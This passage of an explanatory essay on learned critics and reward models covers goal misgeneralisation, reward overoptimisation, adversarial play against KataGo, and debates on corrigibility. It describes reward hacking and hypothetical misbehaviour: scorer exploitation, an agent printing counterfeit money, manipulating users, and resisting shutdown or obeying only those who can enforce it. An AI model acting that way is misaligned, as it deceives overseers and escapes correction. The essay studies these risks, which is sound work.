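to AlphaZero's scores for 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on another 30,000. Each c is the value of a concept in the position, each w is that concept's weight, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's own scores. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in training.

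The first test used only the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece. After about 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth far more than a knight. A second test used six broader concepts. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, began to predict the scores at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important after about 32,000 steps. Control of space began to contribute late, and only slightly.

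Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached similar conclusions by studying games between saved versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the one from 64,000 then did better mainly because it was better at evaluating king safety. Learning material before king safety also fits the idea that networks learn crude, useful features before subtler ones, since material is the cruder measure of who is winning.

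The errors in such a fit can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict Stockfish's evaluation from the activations in AlphaZero's tenth layer. Among the most extreme errors, the prediction was too favourable to White in 12 positions, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. These errors reflected a real difference between the two programs. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to do some of the looking ahead.

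The main weakness is that a concept can predict a score without helping to produce it. In the earlier set of 1,000 answers, 950 were either true and believed or false and disbelieved. Suppose the chatbot's critic gives an answer +1 if the rater believes it and −1 if not, whether or not it is true, and a tester tries to predict the scores from truth alone. Truth would account for about 60% of the variation in the scores, and the tester might conclude that the critic values honesty. If the tester also included the rater's belief, the weight on truth would fall to 0. The result therefore depends on the list of concepts, which has to include the main alternatives to the one the tester hopes to find.

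Changing a concept directly would give better evidence than using it to predict the critic's output, but many concepts can't be changed without changing others. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. A tester could alter the network's activations instead, but this might put the network into a state it never reaches in play, where its output could be meaningless.

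A list of human concepts will also miss anything people have no name for. In 2023, Lisa Schut and several of McGrath's co-authors tried to avoid this by extracting concepts from AlphaZero, and four grandmasters solved more of the related puzzles after studying its moves. This works when the network has found something a person can learn, but there might be nothing to teach if it relies on many small, unrelated rules. A good fit on ordinary positions is weak evidence about unusual ones, since opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs by creating positions where the programs' value estimates were wrong.

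### Scoring every possible answer

When answers are very short, a tester can score every possible one and doesn't need to choose features or concepts in advance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every one-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. There are about 128,000 such answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

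The complete rankings showed the leanings towards "Love" or "Freedom" that Christian and colleagues later traced to the underlying language models, but they also revealed preferences that few people would have thought to test. The smallest model ranked "pathologist" near the bottom, alongside "killers" and "massacres", probably because the word often appears in texts about death.

More seriously, models gave low scores to references to groups of people, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be an unintended effect of training for harmlessness. Hateful text often mentions these groups, so a model that learns to mark down such text may learn to mark down the mention too. The mention would then be a proxy for hatefulness, and it would do harm by lowering the scores of text that discusses these groups without hatred.

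The models also scored common tokens higher than people's preferences would justify, and their scores depended on how the question was framed. When asked for the greatest thing, they distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. A negatively framed question reversed this pattern. A tester who uses only one wording may therefore measure the effect of the wording along with the preference.

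One-word answers are unlike most of what these models score in practice. A low score for a group's name as the greatest thing ever is a reason to test how the model scores an essay about that group, but it doesn't show how the essay will score. The number of possible answers grows too quickly with length to score them all, so Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for longer sequences with high or low scores. This method can find striking examples but can't show that it has found them all.

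Reward models are easier to study than critics because some developers publish them, while a language model's critic is usually discarded after training. The same search would work on a critic's value head, the final layer that turns the network's activations into a score, but the results would need a different interpretation. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a critic scores an unfinished one by predicting how it will turn out. A critic might therefore give a high score to "Sorry" as the first word of a reply only because the word tends to come before a careful correction that raters like. To test whether the critic values the apology itself, the tester would have to hold the rest of the reply fixed or show the critic how it ended. The value neurons that Xu and colleagues found inside language models don't fill this gap, because the researchers selected them for predicting correct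 answers, not for ranking outcomes in general.

### Comparing the scores with the actor's choices

The actor may not do what the critic scores highly. To check, a tester can change the environment so that following the critic leads to a different place than following some other rule.

Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by letting the player walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest scores when the player was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor that shared this preference would have stopped there, or gone back after passing through. But in all 114 cases where the player reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

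The researchers conclude that actors and critics have different inductive biases. The two parts shared most of one network and separated only near the end, so they had much the same features. But training required the actor to choose moves, and moving right was usually a good choice wherever the player was. The critic had to predict how soon the reward would arrive, and a wall was a good sign that it was close. This difference in tasks could explain the result even if both parts had the same preference for simple functions. In either case, a tester who measured only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that this could happen even if the critic had learned the true value function.

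They also tested whether an actor would follow color or shape. During training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" worked equally well. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The actor went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those where the red line lay directly in its path.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find objects in three colours and four shapes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. The earlier result, which suggested a preference for colour over shape, may have depended on the particular colours and shapes involved, so one pair of objects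 is too few to establish a general bias.

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score, with

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, and those scores correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.73% of the rest. The agents had therefore developed fairly consistent preferences between objects that had never appeared together in training. The scores summarise the actor's behaviour and may not match the critic's values, but a tester could compare how the two rank each object.

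Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Features of the first goal kept some of their value even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise. The linear critic from earlier behaves the same way. If it starts with weights of 0 and learns to score a red cross at 10, red and the cross shape each get a weight of 5. When it then learns to score a red diamond at 10, red already provides 5, and the remaining 5 is split equally between red and the diamond shape. Red ends at 7.5, the diamond shape at 2.5, and the cross shape stays at 5. If the red diamond had come first, the two shapes' weights would be swapped.

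Brown and Young built a forecasting method on this idea. It represents an agent's goals by a few variables, adjusts them by simulating training on the same sequence of goals, and then predicts the agent's choices. They report that the predictions are accurate, including for kinds of training sequence they hadn't used to fit the method. This is close to the forecast a designer would want for a critic, although here the designers knew all the relevant features in advance.

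In another test by Langosco and colleagues, the player collected keys as a means of opening chests, and only opening a chest brought a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth having. Test levels reversed the ratio, so the player could use only half the keys. It usually collected all of them before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed its inventory in a corner of the screen.

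Before inferring a goal from behaviour like this, the tester should check that the behaviour is goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to do this in a simple grid. They calculated how probable a path would be if the player were heading for a fixed square, averaged over all the squares, and if it were following a simple rule about the cell in front of it. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For a player that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments.

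These experiments suggest that networks favour proxies that are easy to detect or that come up often. Following a direction is easier than finding a small coin, and a player picks up keys before it can open chests. The experiments also show that a proxy can be specific to one part of the system. But they can't show how often a large language model would go wrong in similar ways. The game networks started from random weights, so they had no human concepts to draw on, and the ones in CoinRun had no memory and no separate world model. They couldn't have recognised that they were being tested. Their rewards were also correct in every training level, whereas the chatbot's ratings are sometimes wrong.

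### Choosing training situations that separate the candidates

A tester who finds that a critic values the wrong feature can try adding training situations in which that feature and the right one don't occur together. In the earlier example, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels largely fixed the problem, and that moving it in a larger share of levels helped more.

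A player who runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed a visible coin slightly less often than that. The actor may therefore have been slightly drawn to the coin, although the coin had no measurable effect on the critic's scores.

Varying the situation doesn't help much if the variation doesn't separate the candidates. In a maze experiment, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. As long as the cheese is always near the corner, going there first and then looking for cheese works well in every training maze. Only mazes with the cheese far from the corner would count against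 that rule, but even a small share of them would do so.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct the reward instead of the mazes. They described the task and the agent's behaviour to GPT-4, and 80% of its responses noted that the cheese and its location always went together. They then collected the agent's paths in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, asked GPT-4 which paths were better, and trained a reward model on its answers. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this new reward, and it generalised better in seven of the ten settings. It did not improve when the cheese had never moved, because in those mazes even a perfect reward for finding cheese also rewards reaching the corner.

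Both remedies need somebody, or some program, to identify the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find the useful levels without knowing the proxy. The method depends on regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

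Here π is the agent's way of acting, θ is the level, and the maximum is over all the alternatives π′.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and returns run from 0 to 1. An agent that always goes to the corner gets 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.99. Ordinary training aims for the highest average, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible result, this agent is good enough. The paper's first theorem generalizes this: if the share of levels that separate the proxy from the true goal is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, an agent that pursues only the proxy can count as nearly optimal. The theorem doesn't predict which agent training will find. In CoinRun, a 2% share of levels separating the proxy from the true goal was enough to make a large difference.

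Now suppose a second program always tries to choose the levels where the agent's regret is highest. It would soon pick mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the agent's regret is 1, and continue until the agent learned to look for cheese. By the second theorem, an agent trained successfully in this way is safe from the proxy under any mixture of the available levels. This is because the best agent could have a regret of 0 in every level, so an agent within 0.01 of the best has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, and its average regret over any mixture can't be higher than that.

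The second program has to look for high regret, not just low returns. If it looked for low returns, it could keep choosing mazes where no agent can reach the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from them. In practice, the program has to estimate regret because the best possible return is unknown. In simple grid worlds, current methods of this kind generalised correctly more often than ordinary training did. The more advanced methods failed less often, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that some failures remained.

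The method assumes that the designers can build the separating levels and that the reward in them is correct. The second assumption fails for the chatbot, because the questions that separate truth from the rater's belief are the ones that raters get wrong. A program that calculated regret from the ratings would find those questions whenever the chatbot answered them honestly, since raters would have scored a popular falsehood higher. It would then keep asking them until the chatbot learned to give the falsehood. Choosing situations by regret makes a system follow its reward more closely, so it would worsen the effect of mistaken ratings.

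Another approach is to find situations where candidate reward functions disagree and ask people which one they meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with a program called ACE. ACE used 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward, to construct two reward functions that both fitted the original training. One rewarded getting the coin and the other rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then choose between them by looking at an example of what each rewarded.

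| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both rewards equally | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

Ordinary training's result is less impressive when compared with that of an agent that only moves right. ACE did better but still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The company that owns ACE ran the test, and the algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

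The idea could still be useful for the chatbot, because a person who can't tell whether an answer about medicine is true may easily choose between a chatbot that gives its best estimate of the truth and one that rewrites its own ratings. This works only if the program produces an example that shows the difference and one of its candidates is close to what the designers intended. In CoinRun the two candidates were a coin and a wall, which anyone could tell apart.

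## What the learned values favour outside training

A designer can test a critic on a few thousand situations, but a system that plans with the critic may compare millions of plans, most of which no tester has thought of, and act on the one with the highest score. An error too rare to show up in a test can therefore determine what the system does.

### How search selects a critic's errors

Suppose a system compares plans that are all equally good. The critic's score for each plan has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic is right on average, but the system chooses the plan with the highest score, which here is the plan with the largest error.

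| Plans compared | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 trillion | 7.1 |

The critic is equally accurate in every row. The winning plan's error grows only because the system chooses from more plans, each with its own error. It grows slowly, staying below √(2 ln n) for n plans.

This search does no harm, because every plan is equally good. Suppose instead that the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then scores about 4.6 above average, and about half of that, 2.3, is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind. The real share of a plan's apparent advantage is

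Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the predicted advantage is real, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is still about 1.0 better than average. Under these assumptions, a longer search always finds better plans on average, though they turn out worse than the critic predicted.

Real errors may break the assumptions in ways that help or hurt. A critic that overrates every plan by 5 still ranks them correctly. A million variations on one idea probably share most of their errors, so searching through them involves far fewer than a million independent errors.

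Errors can also be rarer and larger than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose a critic overrates one plan in 10,000 by 100 points and scores all the others perfectly, and the best plan is worth 10. Its average error is 0.01, and a tester who checks 100 random plans has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. A system that compares 10 plans has a 0.1% chance of encountering an overrated one. That chance rises to 9.5% with 1,000 plans and almost 100% with 100,000. An overrated plan with a true value of −80 would score 20 and beat every good plan. We therefore can't rely on a low average error unless we also know how large the worst errors are and how many plans the system will compare.

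The worst case for search is an error that grows with something the search can increase. Suppose an answer's true quality is 4w − w², where w is the amount of praise it contains, and w was always between 0 and 1 in training. A critic that learned to score answers as 3w would never have been off by more than 0.25 in training. But if the search can raise w to 5, the critic gives that answer a score of 15 while its true quality is −5, so more search makes the result worse.

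People usually call this family of problems Goodhart's law. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Skade expects the effect to get stronger as systems get smarter, because a smarter system searches over more options.

### What happens when systems optimise a learned score

The effect was first a problem in critics that score individual actions. In many such methods, the training target is the reward plus γ times the highest score among the next available actions. Taking the highest score selects overestimates, and the next update passes them back to the previous situation. With ten equally good actions and errors like those above, each step adds about 1.5 to the estimate. If that happened at every step with γ = 0.99, the estimates would be about 150 too high.

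A system that is still acting will try the overrated action, get less reward than the critic predicted, and correct the estimate. A system that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't do this. In 2019, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues showed that standard methods trained on another system's recorded experience could do much worse than the system that had collected it, because the critic gave unrealistic values to actions missing from the data. They addressed this by letting the learner consider only actions similar to the recorded ones.

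Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, so that they would know the true score of every answer. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They optimised language models against these smaller models with PPO and with best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Independent bell-curve errors can't produce that fall, so the small reward models must have had a more harmful kind of error.

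To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of

ln(new probability / old probability)

over the answers that the optimised model gives. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the true score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

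where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. By the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to where it started at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, for example, it would take about 50 billion answers to lose the whole gain. In reinforcement learning the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

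Larger reward models and more data both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A language model five times the size of the standard one peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between its two scores. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects more capable systems to exploit their scorers faster, but both models were small by present standards, and neither was planning against the scorer.

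The problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also describes these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

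How much optimisation can a given amount of data support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among answers whose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, the bound stops rising, and further optimisation risks exploiting the scorer's errors.

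Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. If p is 1, then 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 12.2 and a gain of at most 4.9σ. A million comparisons support 14.5 and 5.4σ, so ten times the data raises the limit on the gain by 9%. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted much better than the alternatives. However, their proof concerns the best possible use of the data, and a real scorer may do harm well before reaching the limit.

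Two studies from October 2026 describe the decline in specific tasks. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO on a proxy reward. On 320 questions outside the training data, 141 of the model's answers went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

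*CriticHack* (2026) found that robots trained on learned visual rewards got better at their task while one particular kind of failure became more common. Anyone tracking only overall success would have missed this. For one visual reward model, evaluation had also masked a weakness on the cases that optimisation then made more frequent. This is another reason to distrust averages, because optimisation changes which situations come up and an average over the old situations can miss the new ones.

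The clearest example of confident error comes from the board game Go. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 90% of its games, though it played poorly by ordinary standards. It lured KataGo into positions where it could capture a large ring of stones, and KataGo gave itself a high chance of winning until shortly before the capture. KataGo searches thousands of positions ahead, but the search relied on the same faulty evaluations. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several repairs, including training against such attacks and changing the type of network. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every repaired program.

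The Go results show that large errors exist and are hard to remove. But an opponent was looking for KataGo's errors, and a planning system has no such opponent, so the results don't tell us how often it would run into such errors by itself.

### Whether the planner would propose the plans the critic misjudges

Byrnes has described a possible route to catastrophe in which a system plans with a world model and a learned critic, and the critic doesn't match the reward. In the online discussion of Byrnes's model, Abram Demski, who wrote the posts collected in *Pointing at Normativity*, suggested that a satisfactory critic must do more than predict well on average. It must never be catastrophically wrong, or must be so only with very low probability.

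What counts as a "very low" error rate depends on how many plans the system compares. If the critic catastrophically overrates one plan in a billion, a system that compares a thousand random plans has a one-in-a-million chance of encountering such a plan, while a system that compares a billion has about a 63% chance.

Byrnes replied that the critic might not need to be accurate if the system did nothing whenever its best plan scored below zero. The critic would then only have to score every catastrophic plan below zero. He imagines a crude detector inside the critic that lowers the score of any plan resembling murder, deception or things respectable people don't normally do. Such a system could have rather strange values and still be safe. But the detector would have to catch every catastrophic plan, and the system would still have to find some useful plans that scored above zero. Nobody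 could use the system for tasks where doing nothing is dangerous, such as driving a car.

Another reply is that the system may never consider the plans its critic misjudges. One participant in a long online argument on this question counters with the example of an agent that is supposed to make money. Its critic rates counterfeit notes as highly as real ones because its training included no counterfeits. An agent clever enough to think of opening a restaurant or a printing shop can also think of printing money. It would then choose that plan, and its critic would rate the result highly.

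The other participant answers that the agent's actor learned from plans that brought in real money, and counterfeiting takes different steps. The agent never reached a state with counterfeit notes in it, so the critic's high score for that state never strengthened anything in the actor. Training also never rewarded a thought like "look for mistakes in how I score plans". People's values are flawed too, but they mostly manage because they don't go looking for plans that would fool them.

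Both participants agree that the agent wouldn't want to deceive *itself*. If it imagines tampering with its own memory so that it believes it is rich, the predicted future contains no money, and its current critic gives that future a low score.

The two participants disagree about how much an actor absorbs from its critic. If a critic slightly overrates blue diamonds, training will make the actor favour whatever produces them, and it may start painting when it first enters a room with a bucket of blue paint. The first participant adds that an actor doesn't copy its critic exactly, but there is no reason to expect the actor's errors to cancel out the critic's. The second says that if the world model can tell counterfeit notes from real ones, the critic can use that distinction too. It can, but it won't necessarily use it correctly. Nothing in training separated the two kinds of money, so the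 ratings didn't determine how much weight the critic puts on "counterfeit", just as they didn't determine the balance between truth and belief on the chatbot's easy questions.

The reply is strongest for systems like those trained with PPO, where the finished actor runs without the critic, or for a planner that evaluates only a few proposals from a conservative actor. AlphaZero's search could also miss the move its critic would have scored highest. The reply weakens as the search broadens or the actor trains longer on the critic's scores.

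The second participant offers an analogy with pictures. Suppose a program that generates realistic faces makes 10,000 of them, and we keep the five that a flawed face detector scores highest. We will probably still get faces, even though some meaningless patterns would score higher. The participant is predicting this rather than reporting an experiment, but the prediction seems good. If one generated picture in a billion were a meaningless pattern that fooled the detector, only about one in 100,000 batches of that size would contain one.

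Best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments closely matches this procedure, because an unchanged language model made all the proposals and nothing searched for loopholes. The true score still eventually fell, so a scorer's harmful errors can lie within the range of ordinary proposals, at least when the scorer is small. In those experiments the errors reduced the quality of answers, but the results don't show how often an ordinary proposal would be catastrophic.

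### Pessimistic scores and limited search

If a critic's large errors are mostly in unfamiliar situations, designers can lower the scores of plans the critic is unsure about. One way is to train several critics and subtract their disagreement from their average score. Suppose their scores for a familiar plan average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their scores for a strange plan average 12 with a standard deviation of 6. The strange plan has the higher average, but subtracting one standard deviation gives 7.5 for the familiar plan and 6 for the strange one.

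Some theory supports this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a system trained on the best-fitting reward function can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the data cover the relevant situations well enough. *PIRA* (2025) reports that, in practice, combining several reward models gives partial protection and many more elaborate methods are hard to apply.

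Pessimism can't correct an error that all the critics share. Ten critics trained on the same mistaken ratings may all learn to value the rater's belief, and they will then agree that a popular falsehood deserves a high score. Disagreement between critics is more useful against quirks that differ between training runs, like those of the ten reward models described earlier. A very pessimistic system would also reject many of the things people want advanced AI for, such as a cure that nobody has tried, because they are unfamiliar.

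Designers can also keep retraining the scorer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which a language model could exploit. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model with information from the language model's internal state, so that the language model has no fixed pattern to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining with new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Such retraining also requires people to recognise bad answers and to survive the first serious mistake.

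A third approach is to limit the search. If an actor proposes a catastrophic plan once in a million tries, a system that chooses among 1,000 of its proposals has at most a 0.1% chance of considering one, however bad its critic is. This guarantee depends entirely on the actor. It also weakens with use. After 1,000 such decisions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one catastrophic plan has come up.

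Developers more often limit the KL divergence from the original model, which gives a much weaker guarantee. If the original model does something catastrophic once in a million answers, a divergence of only 0.08 is enough to raise that to once in a hundred, provided the optimised model changes nothing else. Choosing the better of two answers produces a larger divergence, 0.19, but can at most double the original risk. The divergence is an average over answers, so it can stay small even when one rare kind of answer becomes much more common. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training, when the logged divergence was still below 0.01. Training software often logs the divergence per token, in which case the total for a long answer would be considerably higher, but the result still shows that a low logged divergence doesn't prove the model has changed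 little.

Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty did not improve the true score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their settings.

Turner has argued that sensible agents would limit their own search, because looking through every possible plan takes a lot of computation and also turns up plans that exploit the agent's mistakes. He is surely right about the computation, but the plans a system skips to save time aren't necessarily the ones its critic misjudges. Someone still has to find a way to limit the search so that it excludes more bad plans than good ones.

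### When the world model's concepts change

Even a critic that scores every training situation as the designers intended can go wrong later if the concepts it scores change.

Suppose the chatbot's world model knows little about people at first and represents "what the user wants" as a single quantity. The critic gives it a weight of 10. As the world model improves, it separates what the user feels like having now, what they would endorse after thinking about it, and what they would say they wanted after the chatbot had worked on them for a week. If the old quantity disappears from the world model, the critic has to build its score out of the new ones:

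score = w₁ × (present urge) + w₂ × (considered wish) + w₃ × (wish after persuasion)

If the three always agreed in past conversations, any weights that add up to 10 give the same scores as before. The chatbot serves its users if all the weight is on w₂, but manipulates them if it is all on w₃. This is the same ambiguity as between truth and the rater's belief, except that it appears after the designers have finished their tests. If training continues, new ratings can help settle the weights, though the raters' mistakes will also affect them. If training has stopped, the system needs its own procedure for connecting its old values to its new concepts, which Skade calls rebinding.

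Byrnes expects training to continue, because he thinks a system that learns a new idea in conversation must keep updating its critic to find out when the idea is useful. Demski doubts this. He thinks a network trained on enough variety can learn new ideas without changing its weights, as language models already do within a conversation. If Demski is right, a system might reinterpret its values in the middle of a task, without a new training run in which designers could notice the change.

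One commenter on Skade's essays suggests another solution, based on the preferences people already have about how others should understand them. Someone who likes both dancing and sugar doesn't want a helper to work out that sugar gives more pleasure per hour and keep them at home eating it. The commenter would rather have an AI go back to an earlier, less detailed model of him than use a detailed one to control him. This rule is attractive, but the system has to value it before its concepts change and notice in time that they are about to change.

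### Why helpfulness doesn't rank whole futures

Skade thinks a gap would remain even if the critic really did value helping its operators, in the ordinary human sense, and its concepts stayed the same. An early chatbot compares replies in a conversation, but a far more capable system can affect the whole future, so its preferences have to cover which futures are better. This matters even if the system never imagines entire histories of the universe, as long as its choices lead to very different ones.

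Helpfulness is mainly a property of actions, and there are many ways to turn it into a ranking of futures. For example, in one future the operators learn to manage by themselves and ask the system for help ten times. In another, they become dependent on it and ask a million times. The system helps them equally well each time in both futures.

| How the system adds up helpfulness | Which future it prefers |
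|---|---|
| Total help given | The dependent one |
| Average quality of help | Neither |
| Fewest problems left for people to bring | The independent one |

These rules could all agree in ordinary conversations, where the chatbot can't change how many requests people will make over their lives. Skade has a similar worry, that a system might change people's minds so that it can help them even more. But Skade hasn't worked through how helpfulness would generalise, and says it might turn out well. The hoped-for system would protect the world from other dangerous AIs and then ask people what they want to do next.

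A system could also care mostly about the near future, which would limit the damage from a strange ranking of distant futures. Skade thinks the distant future would then depend on whatever weaker preferences the system had about it.

### Extrapolated volition and the nearer targets

If helpfulness doesn't settle the ranking, designers could try to list everything people value, but the list is long. The philosopher William Frankena's list includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Skade thinks most of these depend on emotions or brain circuits that nobody fully understands and that an AI would lack, so teaching a system to value each one directly looks very hard.

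Skade's alternative is to specify human values indirectly. The system already has a model of people, so it could use that model to predict how a person would judge a plan. This is much simpler than specifying the values themselves, but the obvious version has several problems. People have urges they would rather not have, so the system should follow the values they endorse. It must not be able to succeed by making people's values easier to satisfy. People can also be wrong about their own values. For example, some past defenders of slavery might have changed their minds with more knowledge and more time to think.

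The question then is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Someone could become wiser in many ways, and these may lead to different answers. Skade therefore suggests acting where the extrapolations agree, first for one person and then across humanity. Yudkowsky proposed roughly this in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. Skade admits that the idea is still not precisely defined and often serves as a placeholder for whatever the right definition turns out to be.

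One objection is that the extrapolations may agree on too little. A commenter on Skade's essay argues that the answer depends on which direction we idealise people in, and that nothing determines which direction is right. Carlsmith has raised similar doubts about idealised values in general. The commenter prefers a "long reflection", in which people take their time deciding what to do with the future and keep more of the power themselves.

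The same commenter also thinks developers will aim instead for AI that does what its users tell it, because companies want this and it is easier to sell than AI that looks after humanity until the end of the universe. It may also be easier to build, since "do what this person means by what they say" covers much less than "do what this person would want over all possible futures". Instructions can have unwanted consequences, but people can avoid the worst of them by not giving commands as vague as "green the desert".

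Skade and Yudkowsky agree that nobody should aim for extrapolated volition now, and Yudkowsky describes it as far too complicated for a first attempt. They disagree about how much easier the nearer targets are. Skade wrote most of the argument about the chatbot's critic with helpfulness and following instructions in mind, not the values of all humanity. "Follow instructions as intended" has the same problem as honesty. Predicting whether the user will be pleased fits the ratings better, and in this case it is also easier.

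Skade's preferred nearer target is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. If we knew the 10,000 steps needed to cure cancer, we could write a program that carries out the next step unless somebody has asked it to stop, and it would have no reason to resist. Nobody has such a list, so the system has to search for a plan that ends in a cure, and most such plans go better if nobody turns the system off. Giving the system a separate desire to be shut down could lead it to provoke people into shutting it down. Skade considers corrigibility an unsolved problem even for designers who could give a system any goal they liked.

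Still, the commenter seems right that the nearer targets are a better match for training by ratings. A rater can check whether the chatbot followed a simple instruction or stopped when told to, but not what humanity would want after long reflection. But every shutdown request in the ratings would come from a time when the system couldn't have refused, so a critic could predict all those ratings by valuing either obedience in general or obedience only to people who can enforce it.
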